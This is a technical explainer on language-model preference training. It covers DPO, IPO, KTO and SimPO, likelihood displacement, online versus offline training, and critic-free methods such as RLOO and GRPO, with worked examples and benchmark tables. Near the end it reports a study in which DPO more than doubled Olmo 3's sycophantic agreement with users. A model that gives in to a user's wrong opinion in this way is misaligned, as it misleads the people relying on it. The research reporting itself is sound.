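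A month later the Allen Institute for AI tried the same recipe on larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues, in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), write that they chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and present it as a way to train large models on feedback without the engineering that PPO requires. To their surprise, Zephyr's settings worked unchanged at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest run took about seven days on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips. The results for that model, called Tülu 2, were as follows:

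| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended questions, win rate) | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.49 | 7.89 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 53.6 | 35.8 |

DPO raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers and left knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged. The answers also grew about 40% longer, which may account for part of the gain. Ivison and colleagues attribute the sharp drop on TydiQA to the training data, which was mostly in English at both stages.

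In January 2024, Mistral AI reported in *Mixtral of Experts* that it had used SFT followed by DPO for the chat version of its Mixtral 8x7B model. Lambert also lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the 2024 models that used DPO or a variant of it. By January 2025, the Allen Institute had applied DPO to a model of 405 billion parameters, up from 6 billion twenty months earlier. The checkpoints released with *Tulu 3* (2024) show DPO as the middle stage, after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert thinks DPO's greatest effect was to allow people with little compute to experiment with post-training at all.

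### IPO, KTO and SimPO

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods from the same period as DPO that also train on preferences without reinforcement learning. One is SLiC-HF, which Lambert considers the first modern method of this kind. Its loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred response above that of the rejected one until the gap reaches a fixed size, and an added imitation term keeps the model writing sensible text. Another, RRHF, still needs a reward model to rank the responses. Researchers later proposed dozens of variations on DPO's loss. IPO, KTO and SimPO are three of the best known, and each changes a different assumption. Lambert judges the choice among the variations far less important than the choice of starting model and data.

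**IPO** (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in October 2023, addresses overfitting. Most datasets contain only one judgment per pair, so the preference looks certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, certainty corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss accordingly keeps falling, if ever more slowly, as the two responses move apart, and $\beta$ no longer sets a firm limit on the distance from the reference model. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

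$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is a difference of 5 nats, so training would increase the difference of 3 in the worked example and reduce a difference of 8.

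**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), from Ethayarajh and colleagues in February 2024, does away with the pairs. It needs only single responses with a label of good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users of a chat service leave behind. With no second response to compare against, KTO compares the log-ratio of each response with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the current KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. For a good response the loss is proportional to

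$$1 - \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0\right)\right),$$

and for a bad one the sign inside $\sigma$ flips. Separate weights for the two kinds of label compensate for a dataset with many more of one than of the other. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The curve is flat at both ends, so a response that the model has very badly wrong has little influence on training, whereas in DPO it would have nearly the full weight. This helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if the example is merely difficult.

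**SimPO** (simple preference optimization), from Meng, Xia and Chen in May 2024, removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

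A language model generates text according to its own token probabilities, but DPO's implicit reward depends on the ratio of those probabilities to a reference model's. Under DPO, a preferred response can therefore have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one and still be less probable. SimPO's score avoids this mismatch. It also divides by length to address the tendency toward longer answers, since DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens and a long response has more of them to contribute. However, SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so training must rely on a low learning rate and a short run to keep it there.

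## Where DPO falls short of training on fresh samples

The model generates no text during a DPO run, so the training doesn't adjust to what the model would currently write. The loss can keep improving while a preferred response becomes less likely and responses that no labeler judged become more likely. In 2024, several teams compared this offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training, which uses responses that the current model has just generated. Online training usually performed better. Later work closed much of the gap by applying DPO's loss to freshly generated pairs of responses.

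### Both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 nats and that of the rejected one by 15, the implicit rewards are $-0.5$ and $-1.5$. The margin is 1, and the loss is 0.313, less than half its starting value of 0.693. Yet the preferred response is now about 150 times less probable. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, responses outside the pair must have gained the probability that these two lost.

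Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls over training, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It does no harm if the probability moves to a paraphrase of the preferred response. To see where it does go, they reduced the problem to a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and to answers of one token. Each model first had a round of SFT on the preferred answers and then trained with DPO on that one prompt. Some of the results, averaged over ten prompts:

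| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token, before and at its lowest | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

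When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, probability often moved to their opposite. The reason lies in how a language model chooses a token. It computes an internal vector $h$ from the text so far, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_z$ that belongs to that token. The gradient of $\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$ with respect to $h$ is $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, because the normalizing terms cancel. A training step moves $h$ in that direction, so the score of every token changes in proportion to

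$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate for denial and one for emphasis, with "No" at $(1, 0)$, "Never" at $(1.5, 1)$ and "Yes" at $(-1, 0)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(-0.5, -1)$. Adding this difference to $h$ lowers the score of "No" by $0.5$ and that of "Never" by $1.75$, but raises that of "Yes" by $0.5$. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. The subtraction largely cancels what the two answers have in common, and the remainder need not point toward the preferred one.

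For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$, where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors along the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen for high, middling or low scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and with the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, predicted almost none of this change.

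The same team also used DPO to try to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. Both responses were refusals in over 70% of cases. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding an imitation term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores worked better, raising the refusal rate well above its starting point.

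The models had written these responses themselves, so sampling from the model once before training does not protect against displacement. But Razin and colleagues do not think displacement is usually harmful. DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where an answer similar to a good one is often good too.

### Responses outside the dataset

An example from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, shows how much the loss leaves undetermined. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains a single pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the trained policy gives to these two. Their reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

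$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss approaches its minimum of zero as $b$ approaches zero, for any $a$. The policies $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ are therefore both optimal, even though the second gives 0.9 of its probability to a response that nobody judged. The second policy also lowers the preferred response's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Reward maximization under a KL penalty cannot produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy that is optimal for a fitted reward model under the KL penalty also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model.

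The zero in the example makes PPO look safer than it is. A real language model gives every response some probability, as DPO's derivation assumes. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead. The DPO loss is the same as before, and $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ still minimizes it. But the outcome of RLHF now depends on the reward model's score for the third response, which was not in the reward model's training data either. At $\beta = 0.1$, the third response becomes more probable than the first if its score is higher by more than $0.1 \times \ln(0.49/0.02)$, or 0.32. A modest error in the reward model could therefore make PPO favor the wrong response too, although PPO's objective includes a KL penalty for shifting probability to the unseen response, which the DPO loss lacks.

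The proof also covers only which policies have the lowest loss, and gradient descent from the reference model might not reach a bad one. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks that chose among eight responses to each of eight prompts. DPO raised the probability of some unseen responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept those probabilities low and found the best policy.

### The comparisons of 2024

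By early 2024, companies had trained assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude with a reward model and reinforcement learning, but many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that academics were running PPO poorly. They trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model, trained only on general instructions, gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO to 55.4%. Part of DPO's problem was that the starting model had never learned to write responses like those in the dataset. After additional SFT on the dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%, though the second step made the answers much less helpful.

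On Anthropic's dialogue data the gap was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. With 1,000 attempts per problem, of which 10 could be submitted, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which had left it writing meaningless fragments of code. Since the model could solve some of the problems before DPO, the zero looks more like a collapsed run than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO could also fail badly. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, a PPO run with small batches and no rescaling of advantages cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%.

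The fairest comparison of 2024 is *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT and trained it with each method on the same preference data, at most 60,908 pairs. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories, and the model scored 56.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
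|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (model-generated) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (model-generated) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, which is statistically significant but small. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), while DPO was ahead by 2.5 points on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous models, produced the lowest average because they sharply reduced safety.

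The best PPO model, trained on UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 62.8, six points above SFT. DPO on the same data would have gained 4.2 of those points. Switching to PPO added 1.2, and enlarging the reward model added another 0.6. Unlike offline DPO, PPO can also train on prompts without labeled responses. With the large reward model and prompts from the GSM8k training set, PPO raised the score on that school-mathematics benchmark from 46% to 62%.

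These comparisons change several things at once, since PPO and DPO differ in their loss as well as their data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of the data by using the IPO loss in both arms and changing only the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human labelers and also judged the results. On four datasets, the online policies won more comparisons than the offline ones at the same KL distance from the SFT model, and their best results were also higher. The team had tuned the settings only for offline training, so tuning does not explain the online advantage. However, most of the models had only 770 million parameters.

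The follow-up experiments rule out some natural explanations for the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues showed that a wider range of responses does not explain it by saving all the pairs from an online run and training a new model on them. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, but training on the same pairs in random order lost most of the advantage on three of the four datasets. Slight shuffling did no damage, so the responses need not come from the very latest version of the policy. Mediocre responses in the fixed datasets do not explain the advantage either, because pairs written by the finished online policy, which was much better, produced a poor offline model. Including at least one response from the SFT model, from which training starts, in each pair helped more.

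The offline models did learn to pick the preferred response, as the loss trained them to do, and succeeded in 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs. The online models did no better than chance at this, yet they wrote better responses. The dataset's preferred responses became less probable during both kinds of training, more steeply offline. Using larger models, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly.

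### DPO on fresh pairs

Nothing in the DPO loss requires old data. In online DPO, each step goes as follows:

1. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores them.
3. A high-scoring and a low-scoring response become the preferred and rejected members of a pair.
4. The policy takes a step on the DPO loss for these pairs.

In iterative DPO, the policy generates a whole dataset, trains on it and then starts another round. When Xu and colleagues tried this on their safety task, the safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. The second figure was about the same as PPO's, but the answers remained much less helpful. On dialogue, PPO's lead shrank, with GPT-4 preferring PPO's answers 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%. On the introductory APPS problems, however, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% after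 one round, below the 38.6% it had reached with SFT alone.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the samples need to be in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the number of training steps between updates to the weights used to generate responses. In offline DPO, these weights were never updated, so all responses came from the starting model. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a reward model chose the best and worst responses. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of a group of responses in place of a critic. In the table, the MATH500 column gives accuracy, and the other two give GPT-4o's judgments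 of answers to open-ended requests.

| Method | New weights for generation | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
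| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, the methods that refreshed their samples performed about equally well, and refreshing only every 100 steps did not hurt performance. This agrees with Tang's finding that slight shuffling does no harm, and it is useful in practice because the responses for many steps can be generated in parallel. On open-ended requests, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable, and shorter intervals somewhat improved Arena-Hard results. In the mathematics runs, the preferred responses kept most of their probability, and adding an imitation term did not help.

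The figures for open-ended requests need more caution than those for mathematics. The reward model tended to give higher scores to long answers, and the online models' answers grew longer in training. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, and the team considered length when choosing which checkpoint to evaluate, but some bias may remain. DPO runs also diverged without warning until the team changed an Adam optimizer setting. All the results come from one starting model.

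Training on fresh pairs brings back some of the machinery that DPO had removed, because the policy has to generate text again and something has to score it. By the earlier count for 7-billion-parameter models, adding a frozen reward model raises DPO's memory from 126 GB to 140 GB. Generating text in a separate program with its own copy of the policy adds another 14 GB. The PPO pipeline needs 252 GB because it also trains a critic.

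### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

The success of online training on preference data is puzzling. The reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO would use directly, and sampling from the policy creates no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that in an idealized setting the detour gains nothing. Leave out the reference model for simplicity, and suppose that the reward model can express exactly those rewards that are log-probabilities of some policy. Fitting it to the pairs then means finding the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities best explain the labelers' choices, with

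$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

A DPO-style loss finds the same $\hat\pi$ directly. Reinforcement learning, which here uses a bonus for randomness instead of the KL penalty, has an optimal policy proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is also $\hat\pi$.

In practice, online training gave a higher win rate than offline training, with GPT-4o as the judge. The team trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, with the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of steps in both arms. The offline arm used the human comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on those same comparisons picked the best and worst. Even a policy that had already finished offline DPO improved after another round of training on pairs picked by this reward model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online arm hardly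 helped, so extra training examples probably don't explain its advantage.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, judging a route means checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A network can learn the simpler task from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by the simple standard the network has learned, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies that fit the preference pairs, including many that do not correspond to any simple standard of quality.

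Two findings support this. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than a network of the same size that scored responses by their token probabilities, as DPO's implicit reward does. And a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. This evidence is indirect and comes mostly from one task, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals. The explanation is more direct with verifiable rewards, because each checked answer does add information that was not in the original data.

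### DPO in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Recent open models use DPO as one stage among several. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 runs DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, as Tülu 3 did. Earlier work had mainly used preference training to match human tastes, but *Olmo 3* (2025) presents the DPO stage as a way to gain capability beyond what SFT can provide.

The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. For Olmo 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. By that point, training the model to imitate more of the larger model's responses no longer helped, but contrasting them with much worse ones still did. These pairs are entirely off-policy, since the model being trained wrote neither response. Their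 success is hard to reconcile with Tang's results, in which a wider gap in quality did not make up for responses far from the starting model. It fits better with Razin's advice to choose pairs of clearly distinct responses. Olmo 3 is still trained on fresh samples afterward.

A model can also learn unintended behavior from the contrast. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its post-training and measured how often the model wrongly gave in to a user's opinion. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data contained 125,000 of the strong-against-weak pairs, another 125,000 that a GPT model had judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone made the model give in more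 often than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone did.

Other developers have reused the Olmo data, and their experience suggests that even a simple DPO recipe may need changes to work on a different model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the first DPO run converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than it was after SFT. The same recipe had not reduced accuracy in a model without experts. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly over the experts, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning.

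## Training without a critic

Training on fresh samples does not require a critic, the network that supplies PPO's baseline and gives each token its own advantage. In papers published in February 2024, researchers at Cohere returned to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992, and researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both teams computed the baseline by averaging rewards from the run itself, so they did not have to train a second network to predict rewards.

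### REINFORCE and RLOO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat a complete response as a single action. Its reward $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response. REINFORCE samples a response and moves the parameters along

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so every token gets the same advantage, $R - b$. The cheapest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in the run,

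$$b_{\text{MA}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x^s, y^s),$$

where $x^s$ and $y^s$ are the prompt and the response at step $s$.

This moving average needs no extra network or samples, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0, and the policy solves half of its problems overall but succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at one hard problem. With a baseline of 0.5, nine out of ten attempts at that problem get an advantage of $-0.5$. The average direction of the update is still correct, but predictable failures cause large updates. A baseline of 0.1 for this problem would give failures $-0.1$ and successes $+0.9$, which lowers the average squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.09.

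REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. The policy generates $k$ responses, and the baseline for each one is the mean reward of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The baseline for each response excludes that response's own reward because a baseline must not depend on the response it is used to evaluate. The policy samples the responses independently, so the mean reward of the others meets this condition and does not change the average direction of the update.

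With two responses, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)}{2}\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

The second factor also appears in the DPO gradient, but with a different weight. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, and it doesn't depend on how much better the preferred response is. RLOO's weight is half the gap between the rewards, so two responses with nearly equal rewards barely change the model.

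Li and colleagues proposed ReMax in 2023. It also generates an extra response to make the gradient less noisy, but Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO because it makes full use of every sample.

### GRPO

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, give two reasons for dropping the critic. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. And since the reward model usually scores only the last token, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update and takes the advantages from a group of responses to the same prompt:

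1. The current policy generates $G$ responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response receives this advantage.
4. The policy takes one or more clipped updates on the batch, then generates new responses for the next one.

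In symbols, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same as in PPO. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of a response, so a token in an 800-token response counts for one eighth as much as a token in a 100-token response.

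The last term is the KL penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward, so it affects the advantages. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, and the advantages depend only on the scores. Write $u$ for the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty for that token is

$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If a token is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, $u = 0.5$ and the penalty is 0.19. If it is half as probable, the penalty is 0.31. $u$ averages to 1 over the policy's own samples, so the average penalty is the average of $-\log u$, which is the KL divergence.

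REINFORCE++, as *GR2PO* (2026) describes it, also drops the critic and keeps the clip, but normalizes the advantages globally instead of within each group.

### A worked group

Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO uses the mean reward of the other three responses as the baseline for each response. The correct response has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, and each incorrect response has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of $-1/3$.

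In GRPO, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and the others get $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and $-0.5$.) The table shows the other possible outcomes for a group of four, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Correct responses | RLOO, correct | RLOO, incorrect | GRPO, correct | GRPO, incorrect |
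|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.33 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, although a baseline normally shouldn't depend on the response being scored. This only makes the step a little smaller, because the deviation from the group mean is always $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, or three quarters of it in a group of four. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. In a group of sixteen with one correct response, that response's advantage is 3.87 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. With eight correct responses, each one's advantage is 1 under GRPO and 0.53 under RLOO. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always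 gets right.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The denominator in GRPO's formula is then also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it. Such a group takes as much compute to generate as any other, but the only gradient it contributes comes from the KL penalty. If the model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, all responses in a group of four get the same reward 66% of the time. This falls to 19% for a group of sixteen and 0.1% for a group of sixty-four. If the model solves the problem in only 1% of attempts, even a group of sixty-four has equal rewards more than half the time. Hard problems therefore require large groups or a model that already solves them occasionally.

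### What it saves and what it costs

For four networks of 7 billion parameters each, the PPO pipeline needs 252 GB by the earlier count, including 112 GB for the critic. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so they need only 140 GB for the policy, the reference model and the reward model. If a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, they need 126 GB, compared with 238 GB for PPO. Removing the critic therefore saves 44% of the memory with a reward model and 47% without one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, similarly estimates the saving at close to half of a run's memory. Removing the critic also eliminates its training loss, its learning rate and the ways its training can fail.

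Computing the baseline from a group of responses requires more samples per prompt. A batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts with one response each, or 32 prompts with sixteen each. Covering all 512 prompts with sixteen responses each means generating sixteen times as much text, and generation is slow. *What Broke & Why* treats this as a minor drawback, because such runs generate several attempts per prompt anyway. *SLEA-RL* (2026) goes further and says that generating a whole group in parallel takes about as long as generating a single response. That can be true while the GPUs have spare capacity, but once a run keeps them busy with hundreds of responses, adding more takes longer. REINFORCE with a moving average needs only one response per prompt, but its baseline is worse.

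Group-based methods also compute a new baseline for each group and then discard it, whereas a critic can apply what it has learned from one prompt to another. If each response has a 25% chance of being correct, the mean reward of the other three responses in a group of four is typically off by about 0.25, which is as large as the value it estimates. In a group of sixty-four, the typical error is about 0.05.

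### Why PPO may protect against the wrong problems

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a critic is unnecessary for most preference training, even if memory is plentiful. Researchers designed PPO for agents that start from random weights, where a noisy gradient can do lasting damage. A language model after SFT starts from a much better position. Its vocabulary may have 32,000 tokens, but only a few are likely at any point. In the Llama model they examined, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top sixteen together had more than 90%. Gradients should therefore vary less from sample to sample, so there is less reason to accept bias from a critic in exchange for lower variance.

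The other part of the argument is that generating text is equivalent to choosing one action, the complete response, and receiving one reward. When a language model writes a token, the new state is the old text plus that token, and apart from the KL penalty the only reward comes at the end. In a video game, by contrast, the game responds unpredictably to each action, and points may come at any time.

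A single advantage for the whole response is therefore legitimate, but finer-grained advantages could still help. If a proof goes wrong at its tenth line, training with an accurate critic would penalize that line, while REINFORCE also lowers the probability of the nine good lines before it. Whether a critic helps in practice depends on its accuracy, which has to be tested experimentally.

The team first varied $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic's intermediate predictions. They trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose with $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. This supports the claim that bias did more harm than variance in this setting. However, the team measured reward by the reward model's score during training, and nobody judged the quality of the responses from this sweep.

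They then looked at clipping, which on average affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch. Switching it off, and then also removing the probability ratio, slightly improved the reward. However, all their runs took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little chance to move away from the version that had generated the responses. A run that reuses each batch more would probably clip more often.

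### The comparison with PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on the Reddit summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the human-written summaries or the preferred responses in the dialogue data. The "vanilla policy gradient" row shows PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. This method still trains a critic as a baseline.

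| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | no | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The figures are win rates in percent. On dialogue, GPT-4 could also declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% does not mean that the model lost most of its comparisons.

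RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 points on summaries and by 14 and 32 points on dialogue. On Llama, 20 of the 32 points come from switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic but no longer relies on its intermediate predictions. Replacing the critic with a moving average of past rewards adds only 3 more points, and 0.3 and 1.5 points in the other two columns. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so these gains could be chance. The critic, a trained network as large as the policy, was therefore about as useful a baseline as the moving average.

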